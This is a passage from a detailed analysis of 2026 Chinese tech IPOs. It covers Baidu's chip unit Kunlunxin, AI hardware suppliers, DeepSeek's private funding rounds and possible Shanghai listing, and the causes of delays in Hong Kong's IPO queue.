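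Baidu expects Kunlunxin to remain its subsidiary after the listing, which makes the higher figure more believable. If Kunlunxin sold $2 billion of new shares at a total value of HK$50 billion ($6.4 billion), and Baidu bought none of them, Baidu's stake would fall to about 40 per cent. At a total value of $50 billion, Baidu would keep about 55 per cent. To keep more than half, it would need Kunlunxin to be worth at least $15 billion after the sale. A company can sometimes control a subsidiary with less than half the shares, so the lower figure is still possible.

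A value of $50 billion is still very high for Kunlunxin. That is about 340 billion yuan, 16 times the valuation in the private round and up to 170 times reported revenue for 2025. The banks could compare it with MetaX, a chip designer worth about 400 billion yuan in Shanghai in mid-July. But Kunlunxin is selling most of its shares in Hong Kong, where investors paid much less for chip designers in January.

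### Shares for customers

The Information also reported that Kunlunxin had asked investors to buy chips worth three to seven times as much as the shares they wanted. A company that applied for $10 million of shares would have to order $30 million to $70 million of chips.

According to Yang, only some investors received this request, and the figures support this. If the condition applied to the whole $2 billion offering, investors would have to order chips worth $6 billion to $14 billion. That is at least 20 times Kunlunxin's reported revenue for 2025, and the company probably couldn't make that many chips. The request makes sense only for a few large technology companies that need chips anyway. One of The Information's sources said that Tencent was already a customer, and there had been earlier rumours that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was considering Kunlunxin's chips.

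If the report is right, the arrangement would fill Kunlunxin's order book and give large customers a reason to want its shares to rise. It would also make its sales harder to judge, because investors who expect a quick profit on the shares may buy chips they otherwise wouldn't have, and may not order again. When a prospectus appears, it will be worth comparing the major customers with the investors who received shares.

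### Why Baidu wants to list its chip unit

Developing a new series of chips is expensive, and companies spend the money long before they make any sales. In November 2025 Baidu announced the M100 and M300 chips and a series of larger systems due between 2026 and 2030. It wants the later systems to connect up to a million chips. Baidu executives said in August that demand was growing, particularly for inference (running trained models), but that supply might remain tight in the short term.

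Baidu doesn't seem to be short of money. Eastmoney's *百度第三季度GPU云收入增长191%，昆仑芯M100预计年底前具备量产条件* (2026) reports that it had spent $373 million buying back shares since the start of the year. But its third-quarter net profit was only about 1.4 billion yuan, and its advertising business was weak. Kunlunxin's planned $2 billion is almost ten times that profit. Outside investors would let Baidu spend heavily on chips without taking all the risk.

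On 30 June, Baidu's chief financial officer gave another reason for a separate listing. It would make the chip business more neutral and independent, which would help it build a wider base of customers and partners, according to Wallstreetcn's *百度CFO谈“昆仑芯分拆”和“Robotaxi”*. Many of the largest buyers of AI chips in China compete with Baidu. Tencent, for example, may not want to depend on a rival for computing power or tell it how much it plans to buy. But Baidu would still control Kunlunxin after the listing, so competitors would be relying on separate management and public accounts, not separate ownership.

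Neutrality is a reason to separate Kunlunxin from Baidu, but not to choose Hong Kong. Moore Threads and MetaX had listed in Shanghai only weeks before Kunlunxin applied, so chip designers could list on the mainland. By listing in Hong Kong, Kunlunxin could avoid the pre-listing tutoring required on the mainland and raise money it could spend abroad. The smaller Shanghai offering would add domestic investors. If the Shanghai listing moved at Unitree's pace, the exchange would accept an application in about mid-January 2027 and trading would begin in June.

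Kunlunxin's progress since August is unclear. Eastmoney's account of Baidu's results on 16 November mentions no step towards a listing. It reports that the M100, which is designed for inference, should be ready for mass production by the end of 2026. If Kunlunxin was still waiting on 6 December, 339 days after it first applied in Hong Kong, that was slow by the CSRC's usual standards but not late under the plan reported in December 2025, which put the IPO in 2027.

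### The suppliers that filed around 1 July

Kinwong Electronic, which makes printed circuit boards, was one of several "AI hardware" companies that had filed to list in Hong Kong, according to Cailianshe's digest of applications for the week of 29 June to 5 July. Three of the others had the following results for 2025.

| Company | Revenue | Change from 2024 | Net profit | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
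| Linktel | 1,254 million yuan | +41% | 103 million yuan | +11% |
| Lontium | 568 million yuan | +22% | 172 million yuan | +19% |
| Haote | 1,179 million yuan | +16% | 66 million yuan | −14% |

Linktel, based in Wuhan, makes optical modules, as Innolight does. It ranks 11th in the world, with 0.8 per cent of the market. Its revenue has doubled in two years, but in 2025 its profit grew much more slowly than its sales. A small supplier may have to accept low prices to win orders from large customers, so it won't necessarily profit much from a boom in data centres.

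Lontium designs chips that convert and carry video signals between devices, and outsources the manufacturing. It sells less than half as much as Linktel but keeps 30 per cent of its revenue as profit. Its prospectus lists AI applications as one of its markets. Haote manages the energy use of data centres, including those that run AI, and ranks ninth in China in that business.

These companies are easier to list than most model developers because they are profitable and can try to meet Hong Kong's ordinary financial tests instead of relying on Chapter 18C. By contrast, two AI software companies that applied on the same day as Lontium were losing money. SiliconFlow had more than 10 million registered users by the end of April and processed about 580 billion tokens a day that month, but its loss in 2025 was more than six times its revenue. Synyi, which sells medical AI to more than 800 hospitals,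 lost 234 million yuan on revenue of 325 million.

Linktel and Lontium are also already listed on the mainland, in Shenzhen and Shanghai respectively. That could qualify them for Hong Kong's faster review, but only if they expect a market value of at least HK$10 billion. That value would be about 50 times Lontium's 2025 profit and about 83 times Linktel's. Such multiples are common for Chinese technology shares in a strong market, but a fall in the sector could leave either company facing the ordinary review.

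At the CSRC's usual pace, companies that filed on 29 or 30 June would receive clearance between early January and early March 2027, so they would normally still be waiting on 6 December. Their applications were valid on 21 August, so under the new 12-month limit they should remain valid until the end of June 2027.

### A weaker market in the autumn

Adaspace, a satellite maker, was one hardware company that completed its listing. It sold shares at HK$24.90 and raised HK$750 million. The shares opened at HK$24.44 on 13 November and later traded about 1 per cent below the offer price, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI satellite maker Adaspace slips in Hong Kong debut* (2026). That was only slightly worse than the wider market, which was down 0.5 per cent that day.

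Larger hardware offerings had done worse. By the end of November, Innolight's Hong Kong shares had fallen about 39 per cent since their debut and Luxshare's 21 per cent, according to China Money Network's *China Market Weakness Puts Hong Kong's Biggest Stock Listings Underwater* (2026). Eight of the ten Hong Kong IPOs of more than $1 billion that year were below their offer prices. The chip designer Montage Technology was an exception, with a gain of 44 per cent. Maxence Visseau, an investment manager in Dubai, expected companies to keep applying to list in 2027 but thought investors would demand larger discounts.

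This could affect Kunlunxin more than the small suppliers. Kunlunxin wants to raise $2 billion, so it needs many large institutions, and those are the investors who lost money on Innolight and Luxshare. If it has to accept a much lower valuation, Baidu must either give up a larger stake or raise less. Linktel and Lontium can wait more easily because they are profitable and already listed.

In late November China's cabinet promised to support the stock market, but also to scrutinise IPOs more closely and act against "pseudo-tech" companies that take advantage of investors' enthusiasm. Designers of AI chips are unlikely to be counted as pseudo-tech, but a supplier that sells ordinary equipment to data centres and calls itself an AI company may have to justify that label.

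### How CXMT changed the mainland total

Technology companies raised $3.1 billion from mainland listings between 1 January and 18 June 2026, according to LSEG data in the Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. That was more than five times the amount raised in the same period of 2025 and nearly as much as in all of that year, but still far below the 2023 total.

The memory maker CXMT then raised at least $8.6 billion in July, almost three times the total for the first five and a half months and more than the totals for 2024 and 2025 combined. Adding CXMT and Unitree to the June figure gives about $12.6 billion, without counting any other company that listed in the summer. Without CXMT, the sum is about $4 billion, which is still more than in either of the previous two years. The market was therefore recovering modestly before CXMT listed, but the annual total mostly reflects that one offering.

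In June, nearly 50 technology companies had applied to list in Shanghai and Shenzhen, and they planned to raise at least 126.1 billion yuan (about $18.5 billion). CXMT accounted for 29.5 billion yuan of that, and the others planned to raise about 2 billion yuan each on average. CXMT eventually raised nearly half as much as all the applicants together had planned to, which may leave less money for the companies still waiting to list.

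### What Beijing's preference for chips and AI consists of

Chinese regulators favour these companies mainly by deciding who may list and when. After two years of few listings, they have selectively reopened the mainland market. On 17 June 2026, the day Shanghai published its guideline for model developers, regulators also promised to support listings in "future industries" such as quantum technology, nuclear fusion and brain-computer interfaces.

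To make China technologically self-reliant, Beijing wants domestic chip and memory suppliers to have enough money to replace foreign ones. Listings also let earlier investors sell their shares. Li He, a lawyer at Davis Polk, told Reuters that private equity and venture capital funds had waited a long time for this. Once they sell, they can invest the money in younger companies.

Policy can't explain the whole recovery. Companies had raised almost all of the $3.1 billion before the announcements of 17 June, although earlier measures, such as opening the fifth listing standard to AI companies in 2025, may have helped. James Wang of Goldman Sachs saw the Chinese offerings as part of a worldwide wave of AI investment. CXMT's case supports both views, because it needed regulators to approve its offering, but investors wanted so many shares because demand for AI had raised memory prices and the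 company's profits.

### Do hardware companies list faster?

The dates of three companies give only mixed support to the idea that hardware companies list faster than model developers. The idea is reasonable because many hardware companies have profits and several years of accounts, and some have already passed a listing review on the mainland. Reviewers can also judge a factory or a chip in use more easily than the lasting value of a language model.

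| Company | Business | Market | Application | First day of trading | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree | Robots | Shanghai | 20 March 2026 | 19 August 2026 | 152 |
| MiniMax | AI models | Hong Kong | June 2025 | 9 January 2026 | 193–222 |
| Kunlunxin | AI chips | Hong Kong | 1 January 2026 | Not trading by 31 August 2026 | More than 242 |

MiniMax's filing month comes from Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Firms MiniMax, Zhipu Clear Hong Kong IPO Hearings* (2025). The company passed its hearing on 17 December and waited about three weeks to trade, partly because of the Christmas holidays.

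Unitree was the quickest from application to trading, but it took 407 days from the start of tutoring, far longer than MiniMax. Kunlunxin and MiniMax make a fairer comparison because both applied confidentially in Hong Kong. Kunlunxin, the chip company, was slower. It is a subsidiary of a company with a foreign parent, which may have complicated its review.

The CSRC may favour strategically important companies, whether they make hardware or models. Roy Lo, a Hong Kong accountant, thought that chip companies, robot makers and large-model developers all received clearance more easily. A company's choice of market, its ownership and whether it already has a mainland listing probably predict its timetable better than whether it makes chips or models.

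## Whether DeepSeek will list

DeepSeek will probably apply to list in Shanghai in 2027, but it does not appear to have done so by 6 December 2026. On 31 August its listing counted only as "reported", because every account relied on unnamed people and none identified a bank or an auditor. It has counted as "preparing" since September, when the press named CITIC Securities as its adviser. There is still no sign of a tutoring registration, which is normally the first public record of a mainland listing.

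DeepSeek operated for three years on money only from its founder and his hedge fund, so until the spring of 2026 outsiders had good reason to think it would never list.

### Three years without outside investors

Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek in Hangzhou in 2023, also runs High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades using mathematical models. Liu, Yang and Osawa reported in *China’s DeepSeek is Raising Money for First Time, At $10 Billion-Plus Valuation* that High-Flyer owned DeepSeek and had funded it up to April 2026. Gordon thought the fund could afford years more research.

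DeepSeek turned down several offers of investment from China's leading venture capital firms and technology companies, according to The Financial Express' *DeepSeek raising funds at $10b valuation* (2026). Because it had no outside shareholders to demand a return, it could spend on research and release its models for anyone to download.

As a result, DeepSeek had very little revenue. Figures that The Information reported in August 2026 imply about 48 million yuan ($7 million) for all of 2025. Zhipu, a much less famous company, had four times as much revenue in the first half of that year.

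### Why Liang changed course

DeepSeek's independence made it harder to keep researchers. Start-ups often pay staff partly in share options, which give them the right to buy shares later at a fixed price. Options are valuable only if the shares rise above that price. DeepSeek's shares had no market price because no outsider had ever bought any, and JRJ compared its options to blank paper.

Rivals could offer much more. Luo Fuli, a main contributor to DeepSeek's V3 model, left for a salary of about ten million yuan a year at Xiaomi, JRJ reported. Guo Daya, a core researcher on R1, the model that made DeepSeek famous in 2025, joined ByteDance for a package of nearly 100 million yuan. Wang Bingxuan, a main author of DeepSeek's first large model, went to Tencent. DeepSeek has only about 300 employees, so each departure mattered.

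A funding round sets a price for employees' shares, and an IPO eventually lets employees sell them. An unnamed source told JRJ that Liang also hoped to use money from an IPO to pay for better incentives.

Computing costs were the other pressure on DeepSeek. In June The Information reported that Anthropic's powerful Mythos model had alarmed the company and prompted it to raise money. Liang says his goal is artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most intellectual work, which makes it hard for DeepSeek to accept falling far behind.

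Catching up requires much more computing power. An analyst cited in Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026) believed that DeepSeek was already training models with more than 2 trillion parameters, and expected most leading Chinese models to reach 5 to 8 trillion in 2027. DeepSeek is building a large data centre in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia.

The first funding round grew quickly as these plans developed. In mid-April DeepSeek wanted at least $300 million at a valuation of $10 billion. By 8 May it hoped to raise up to 50 billion yuan ($7.35 billion), and in mid-June it closed the round at slightly more than that. Raising $300 million would have been enough to set a price for the staff's shares, but not to build large data centres. The need for computing power probably explains most of the increase, though strong demand from investors must have helped.

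### The first round

The round raised about 51 billion yuan, and Liang was the largest investor. JRJ gives these approximate amounts:

| Investor | Amount | Share of the round |
|---|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng | 20 billion yuan | 39% |
| Tencent | 10 billion yuan | 20% |
| CATL, a battery maker, and an affiliated fund | 5 billion yuan | 10% |
| NetEase, JD.com, IDG Capital and Monolith | 3 billion yuan each | 24% together |
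| Loyal Valley Capital and Shixiang | 1.5 billion yuan each | 6% together |
| National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund | 0.98 billion yuan | 2% |

The terms favoured Liang. Commercial investors accepted a five-year lock-up and received no votes. They invested through a partnership that holds shares in DeepSeek. Liang is the general partner and makes the partnership's decisions, according to Eastmoney's *消息人士：DeepSeek已启动科创板上市筹备 正大量招人* (2026), an article from the 21st Century Business Herald. In return, the investors get early access to financial information and the first chance to invest in later rounds.

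The state AI fund bought its shares directly, with voting rights and no lock-up. Its purchase is the easiest part of the round to verify, because China's company register has listed the fund as a shareholder since 15 July.

Press reports disagree about the valuation. Semafor's *DeepSeek reportedly weighs IPO amid zeal for Chinese low-cost tech* (2026) gives $52 billion, or about 350 billion yuan, while JRJ gives nearly 400 billion yuan. The first could be the pre-money valuation and the second the post-money one, since the round added 51 billion yuan. But Capacity's *DeepSeek eyes $74bn valuation in fresh funding round ahead of China IPO* (2026) cites Reuters for a post-money valuation of 450 billion yuan, which matches neither figure.

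At a valuation of 400 billion yuan, the investors other than Liang together bought less than 8 per cent of the company. The state fund's stake was about a quarter of 1 per cent, far too small to outvote the other shareholders. The fund's special terms matter mainly because they make the state a direct shareholder in a company it considers important.

### The first listing reports

DeepSeek had made no statement about listing as of early June, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek Slated to Raise $7 Billion in Maiden Funding Round*. On 17 June, Shanghai published Guideline No. 10, which let unprofitable developers of large models list. The CSRC's chairman, Wu Qing, promised the same day to support strong model companies that wanted to go public, according to Global Times' *China's top securities regulator to expand support for IPOs in AI field* (2026).

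Three news organisations reported DeepSeek's plans within about a day of each other in mid-July. Bloomberg reported on 14 July that the company had begun preparing for a mainland IPO and might apply as soon as 2026. It aimed to start trading in 2027, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek may file mainland IPO application this year* (2026). According to Wallstreetcn's summary of the same report, DeepSeek was working with accountants to finish its financial statements by the end of December and planned to apply around then or in early 2027.

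The Information, citing three people, reported on 14 July that DeepSeek was planning a Shanghai listing in 2027. By the next day, according to Capacity, Reuters' own sources had described early preparations and an internal target of applying to list in 2026. On 23 July, Gordon said the listing could happen in the second quarter of 2027 at the earliest.

The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg, each with its own sources, reported that DeepSeek was preparing for a mainland listing. That is stronger evidence than one leak repeated by many outlets. The Information and Reuters specified Shanghai, and The Information and Bloomberg gave 2027 as the year. But the reports appeared just as DeepSeek was seeking a second round of private funding, and people involved in that round had an interest in suggesting that an IPO would soon follow, because investors usually pay more if they expect to be able to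 sell. None of the July reports named a bank or an accounting firm, and Bloomberg's sources warned that the dates might change.

### A pause, then a much larger second round

The second round soon ran into trouble. In late July a transcript of remarks attributed to Liang spread online. According to Chinese media, Liang had told investors that AI development relied on Nvidia's chips and that China still lagged behind the United States. In *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, Fan and Li (2026) noted on 25 July that Bloomberg could not confirm that the transcript was genuine.

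Some investors had expected to sign within days. DeepSeek told them verbally that the deal was on hold, partly because Liang was frustrated by the online reports, people familiar with the matter told Fan and Li. DeepSeek did not rule out resuming it later.

The pause was short. The Chinese magazine Caijing reported that DeepSeek had restarted the round and planned to sign agreements in late August, according to JRJ. On 25 August The Information reported that the fundraising was going ahead at full speed.

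DeepSeek's fundraising target also grew. Bloomberg reported a July target of at least 10 billion yuan, at a pre-money valuation of at least 480 billion yuan, while Reuters reported a target of up to 50 billion yuan, at a valuation of about 500 billion yuan. By October the target was around 100 billion yuan ($15 billion), Global Times reported. DeepSeek did not comment.

On 22 October the Wall Street Journal reported that DeepSeek had completed the $15 billion round, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026). Reuters reported the same day that the round still awaited formal completion, according to Radar Digital's *DeepSeek reportedly raised US$ 15 billion with Tencent and CATL* (2026), which put the pre-money valuation at about $75 billion. The difference matters little unless some investors withdrew, and no report suggests that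 they did.

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | June 2026 | Around 22 October 2026 |
| Raised | About 51 billion yuan | About 100 billion yuan |
| Valuation | 350–450 billion yuan, depending on the source | About 500 billion yuan pre-money |
| Lock-up for commercial investors | Five years | Possibly three years |

The new investors reportedly included Boyu Capital, CPE, a fund linked to the chipmaker SMIC and an investment company owned by the city of Hefei. Tencent, CATL and other shareholders from the first round invested again.

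If Liang put in no more money, outside investors now own a little under a quarter of DeepSeek. This estimate assumes the company was valued at 400 billion yuan after the first round and 500 billion before the second. Liang was personally screening investors, partly to keep control and partly to avoid governance problems before an IPO, according to a Financial Times report cited by the broker StoneX (2026).

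The shorter lock-up is better evidence of a planned listing than the sum raised is. DeepSeek was changing its lock-ups and ownership structure to meet STAR Market requirements, according to a Tencent Tech article carried by Wallstreetcn. A company raising money only privately would have less reason to make these changes, especially when investors had accepted stricter terms a few months earlier.

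### CITIC Securities

On 9 September Reuters reported that DeepSeek had hired CITIC Securities to prepare a STAR Market IPO. Its two sources said DeepSeek aimed to begin the process in 2026 but had not decided the timing, size or valuation. Neither company responded immediately, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly hires CITIC Securities for Shanghai STAR Market IPO* (2026).

The 21st Century Business Herald confirmed the news with its own source the same day. CITIC had begun due diligence but had not signed a tutoring agreement with DeepSeek. Tencent Tech's sources said DeepSeek had talked to several leading securities firms, including CITIC. Until CITIC signs a tutoring agreement, DeepSeek could still choose another firm or add a second one.

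These reports are more credible than July's because they name the firm and describe the work it was doing. They also say that an important step was missing, which a source trying to excite investors would probably have left out. But neither DeepSeek nor CITIC has confirmed them, and no public record supports them. For Kunlunxin, by contrast, there is an announcement by its parent company and a tutoring registration.

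### What annualised revenue conceals

Two reports of DeepSeek's revenue appear to conflict. In July The Information put annualised revenue at $400 million to $500 million, mostly from its API. Six weeks later it reported that DeepSeek had revenue of 475 million yuan ($70.7 million) from January to July. At an annualised $500 million, the company would take in about $42 million a month and exceed that seven-month total in two months.

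Both figures can be right if revenue grew extremely fast. Suppose it grew by the same percentage, g, every month. Revenue in each month is then the following month's revenue multiplied by q, where q = 1/(1 + g), and the seven-month total is:

Total = July revenue × (1 + q + q² + q³ + q⁴ + q⁵ + q⁶)

For a total of $70.7 million, July revenue of $33.3 million ($400 million a year) requires growth of about 87 per cent a month. July revenue of $41.7 million ($500 million a year) requires about 143 per cent. The monthly figures would be:

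| Month | At 87% monthly growth | At 143% monthly growth |
|---|---|---|
| January | $0.8 million | $0.2 million |
| February | $1.5 million | $0.5 million |
| March | $2.7 million | $1.2 million |
| April | $5.1 million | $2.9 million |
| May | $9.5 million | $7.1 million |
| June | $17.8 million | $17.2 million |
| July | $33.3 million | $41.7 million |

The lower estimate is easier to believe. DeepSeek earned about $0.6 million a month on average in 2025, so January revenue of $0.8 million would be a plausible increase. The higher estimate would mean that January revenue was only a third of the 2025 average.

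Even the lower one has a problem with timing. The Information published its figure on 14 July, but June's revenue in the table annualizes to only about $210 million. DeepSeek's figure must therefore have come from a week or two in early July, unless growth was very uneven or the company was measuring something else, possibly customer payments. Developers often pay for API use in advance, and a company can count that money as revenue only when they use the service.

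The July figure is therefore better read as an estimate of how fast DeepSeek was growing than of what it would earn in a year. An investment banker told the 21st Century Business Herald that DeepSeek may want to base its prospectus on full-year accounts instead of annualised revenue. That would give it a strong reason to increase sales before the end of December.

On 6 August DeepSeek announced an increase in API charges, and from 17 August it charged twice as much at peak times as at other times. The newspaper reported that customers were paying far more than before. The figures to July predate these changes, so revenue later in the year could be much higher if customers don't leave for cheaper models.

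### Losses and valuation

DeepSeek had a net loss of about 715 million yuan ($106 million) from January to July, one and a half times its revenue. Zhipu lost nearly three times as much in six months. DeepSeek's gross margin was reportedly 44.6 per cent overall and 82.9 per cent for its API. The 21st Century Business Herald repeated these press figures but warned that they did not come from published accounts. The overall margin is probably lower because of the cost of running DeepSeek's free chatbot.

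If the API margin is right, DeepSeek keeps far more of its API revenue than Zhipu, whose margin on the same kind of business was about 25 per cent. But the companies may divide their costs differently, and a developer can make its API look more profitable by counting some of its computing costs as research. An audited prospectus would make the two companies easier to compare.

DeepSeek didn't need outside money to cover losses of this size. At the January-to-July rate, the 51 billion yuan from its first round would cover them for more than 40 years. Raising that much makes sense only if DeepSeek intends to spend far more on chips, data centres and staff. Companies spread the cost of chips and data centres over several years in their accounts, so heavy spending can start well before it shows up as a large loss.

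Investors are paying for that future growth. At $75 billion, DeepSeek's valuation was about 150 to 190 times its July annualised revenue, compared with about 50 times for Moonshot and 41 for Zhipu on their August figures. Using July revenue probably overstates the difference, because DeepSeek's revenue is likely to have grown by the time the round closed in October.

Tencent Tech quoted an unnamed market insider who thought that DeepSeek could be worth 1.5 to 2.5 trillion yuan after listing, three to five times its value in its private round. Tencent, which owns Tencent Tech, is one of DeepSeek's largest outside investors. New shares in Shanghai have made even larger first-day gains, but Unitree's fall after its debut shows that such a valuation may not last more than a few weeks.

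### DeepSeek as a buyer of shares

DeepSeek had already invested in two STAR Market offerings. Its funds put about 175 million yuan into CXMT and 141 million into Unitree, according to JRJ's *传DeepSeek聘请中信证券筹备科创板IPO 计划今年启动IPO进程* (2026). The two investments equalled two-thirds of DeepSeek's revenue for the first seven months of the year.

At the closing prices on the companies' first days of trading, DeepSeek's two stakes were worth about 1.8 billion yuan, a paper gain of nearly 1.5 billion, twice its net loss from January to July. But DeepSeek can't sell the Unitree shares for three years, and by 9 October they had lost about half their first-day value.

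It is unclear whether the reported loss to July includes the gain on CXMT, which began trading on 27 July. If it does, the rest of the business lost about twice the reported amount.

These investments are only weak evidence that DeepSeek wants to list, because a company with plenty of cash might buy shares just to make a profit or support a supplier. But the investments gave DeepSeek some experience of the STAR Market, and CITIC handled Unitree's offering less than a month before reports named it as DeepSeek's adviser.

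### When trading could begin

The 21st Century Business Herald looked for a DeepSeek tutoring registration with the CSRC's Zhejiang office in September and found none. Tutoring has to last at least three months, so the newspaper calculated that DeepSeek needed to register that month to have a chance of applying in 2026.

Unitree is a guide to the rest of the timetable. It began trading 152 days after the Shanghai exchange accepted its application. The table adds those 152 days to the minimum three months of tutoring and leaves out any pre-review by the exchange.

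| To begin trading by | The exchange would need to accept the application by | Tutoring would need to begin by |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2027 | 30 October 2026 | 30 July 2026 |
| 30 June 2027 | 29 January 2027 | 29 October 2026 |
| 31 December 2027 | 1 August 2027 | 1 May 2027 |

The Wall Street Journal reported in October that DeepSeek was speeding up preparations for a possible listing early in 2027. Gonzalez (2026) also wrote in *China's AI leader DeepSeek raises $15B* that analysts expected a listing soon. It looks almost impossible for DeepSeek to start trading before April, because it had not begun pre-listing tutoring by September. An application early in 2027 is more realistic and would also match Bloomberg's July report.

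Gordon's second-quarter date is also unlikely, unless DeepSeek registered in October without the press noticing or the authorities move much faster than they did with Unitree. A registration on 7 December would allow an application in early March and trading in early August 2027. If every stage took as long as Unitree's, trading would begin in January 2028.

DeepSeek might get a faster review because the authorities want strong model developers to list in Shanghai. But it has never published accounts, and reviewers will need to understand its new shareholders and the partnership that holds most of their stakes.

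The July expectation has therefore proved only partly correct. DeepSeek kept preparing to list in Shanghai and found an adviser, but once the autumn passed without a tutoring registration, it had almost no chance of applying in 2026. It could still realistically list in 2027, most likely in the second half.

### Why it might still stay private

Fan and Li reported that DeepSeek's managers told investors research would come before short-term sales. Liang promised at one meeting to keep developing open-source models. Public shareholders might object if the company spent billions on research and then let competitors download the resulting models.

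They would have little power to stop it, though. Liang should still control DeepSeek after an IPO, because Shanghai allows founders to hold shares with extra votes. The fifth listing standard requires a definite plan for making money, but DeepSeek has become more commercial since the summer. It has raised prices, and in September it advertised about 150 jobs, equal to half its workforce. Many of the jobs involve building AI agents and the software that supports them.

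Liang's dislike of publicity is a better reason for doubt. He suspended a funding round worth billions because of leaked remarks, so he may find an IPO very unpleasant. Once DeepSeek applies, journalists will study every draft of its prospectus, and reviewers will question the company in writing about its weaknesses. But Liang restarted the round within weeks and then doubled it, which suggests that bad publicity could more easily delay the listing than end it.

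A prospectus would also reveal information that DeepSeek has kept private. Guideline No. 10 would require the company to explain how it obtains its data, a sensitive subject because of US accusations that Chinese developers copied American models. Investors would also want to know which chips it uses. That is sensitive too, because its founder reportedly described a reliance on Nvidia, whose supply is restricted by US export controls. DeepSeek would have to publish all this earlier in Shanghai than if it filed confidentially in Hong Kong.

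The second round gave DeepSeek another reason to wait. The two rounds raised about 151 billion yuan, more than twice what CXMT raised in the summer's largest mainland offering. Commercial investors have accepted lock-ups of several years, so they have little reason to demand an immediate IPO. DeepSeek could also give its researchers cash without listing by buying back some of their shares at the latest round's price.

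Buybacks would help with pay, but DeepSeek would have to repeat them regularly and use money meant for computing. Listed shares would have a daily market price, and staff could sell them after any lock-up at no cost to the company. No report suggests that Liang has chosen buybacks instead. The reported work with CITIC and the changes to investors' lock-ups both point towards an IPO, because DeepSeek would have had little need for either if it planned to stay private.

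## What delays or stops a planned listing

Most of the companies that had trouble listing in Hong Kong in 2026 said they would try again. Six causes explain most of the trouble, and outsiders can look for signs of each.

| Cause | Sign | Case from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Congestion | Months pass after filing without a hearing | EVE Energy's application came within two weeks of lapsing |
| Very large offerings | Several big share sales in the same weeks | Yongkang called off its listing in the busiest week of July |
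| Falling prices | Similar companies trade below their offer prices | Slender West Lake postponed its offering in October |
| Regulators | The exchange returns an application, or a company changes its timetable | DKE delayed its first day of trading in July |
| A foreign parent | The listing company is registered in the Cayman Islands | MiniMax faces a much higher value test in Shanghai |
| US pressure | A blacklisting or a formal accusation | Zhipu listed in January despite being on a trade blacklist |

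Several of these companies have nothing to do with AI, but they faced the same regulators and investors.

### The Hong Kong queue

In early July more than 430 companies were waiting to list in Hong Kong, Chan reported, citing exchange data. More than 30 mainland companies had less than two weeks before their applications would lapse. They included the supermarket chain Qiandama and even a company as large as EVE Energy, a battery maker already worth over 140 billion yuan on the mainland. Roy Lo, the accountant, told Chan that the backlog was the worst since 2023, when CSRC clearance became a condition for a hearing.

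Other counts of the queue are higher. *Hong Kong's IPO Queue Tops 500 Amid Sponsor Shortage* (Wang, 2026) reported in April that Deloitte had counted more than 560 valid applications. KPMG's *Chinese Mainland and Hong Kong IPO Markets 2026 Mid-Year Review* (2026) counts over 500, including confidential filings, which may explain much of the gap.

Hong Kong had 87 new listings in the first half of 2026, according to The Standard's *Hong Kong records 87 new listings in 1H 2026* (2026). At that pace, 430 companies would take about two and a half years to list. Some will drop out, but a filing alone is still a poor guide to when a company will start trading.

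A shortage of sponsors added to the delays caused by slow CSRC clearance. Banks had cut staff when the market was weak, and by the end of 2025 some bankers were working on as many as 19 listings each, according to GMT8 Press' *400 Companies Queue For Hong Kong IPOs*. Regulators then limited each banker to signing five. The limit should improve the quality of applications, but companies may wait longer for a sponsor.

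The main consequence of a lapse is that the company must spend time and pay fees to update its application. Newer accounts may even help a fast-growing AI company, such as a model developer whose revenue has tripled in six months, unless its losses have grown just as fast.

Lo thought lapses were common among successful applicants but gave no figure for how often companies refile. The AI company Kunlunxin probably refiled in July. Under the new 12-month limit, a lapse in 2027 will be a worse sign than one in mid-2026 was.

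Congestion can also influence where a company lists. It was one of the reasons Ruberry gave for Moonshot's interest in Shanghai.

### Competition from the largest offerings

Nine sizeable Hong Kong listings raised more than $3 billion in the last full week of June, according to Renaissance Capital's *International IPO Weekly Winners & Losers* (2026). Two weeks later, Luxshare's IPO and Zhipu's share placement alone raised about $7 billion (HK$56 billion). That was as much as all Hong Kong IPOs raised in seven average weeks of the first half, when they raised HK$210 billion in total, or about HK$8 billion a week.

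Shares in two small companies fell more than 30 per cent on their first day of trading that week, and a third company, the port operator Yongkang, called off its listing. Steven Leung, the broker who blamed expiring lock-ups and the rush of placements, also told Chan that investors were taking profits on AI shares and that sentiment had weakened in Asia and the United States.

Weak sentiment also mattered, since small companies did not recover once the large offerings were over. Eight of the 14 companies that listed between the start of September and late October fell on their first day, and Medcaptain Medical Technology lost nearly 43 per cent, according to Yicai's *Hong Kong Listing Proceeds to Likely Hit Historic Record This Year* (2026).

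Full-year forecasts still suggest that large offerings took a growing share of the money. The accounting firm EY expected more than 140 IPOs to raise over HK$430 billion in 2026, according to Xinhua's *Hong Kong IPO proceeds set to hit 5-year high in 2026* (2026). Subtracting the first half leaves about 55 IPOs and HK$220 billion for the second, so the number of IPOs would fall by about a third while the average raised would grow from roughly HK$2.5 billion to HK$4 billion.

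A small company's planned listing date is less certain if a very large company is selling shares at the same time. The large company's size can also be a problem for its own listing, because it needs so many buyers.

### AI share prices after August

Zhipu and MiniMax shares both lost more than half their value between late August and 22 October. That day MiniMax closed below its offer price of HK$165 for the first time, according to Eastmoney's *MiniMax破发！大模型价格战白热化 双雄回撤均超八成* (2026).

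| Date | MiniMax | Zhipu |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 peak | HK$1,330 (March) | HK$2,980 (22 June) |
| Late August | About HK$350 (31 August) | HK$1,000 (low on 18 August) |
| 22 October, close | HK$160.70 (−6.5%) | HK$460.80 (−7.1%) |
| 16 November, during trading | Down over 13% | Down over 10% |
| 25 November, during trading | Down over 8% | Down over 11% |
| 3 December, close | Up over 19% | Up over 3% |
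| 4 December, close | Up over 17% | – |

The November figures come from Eastmoney's *港股大模型概念股走低 MINIMAX跌超13%* and *港股大模型股震荡走低 智谱跌超11%* (both 2026). Zhipu's shares were still worth about four times their offer price after the October fall.

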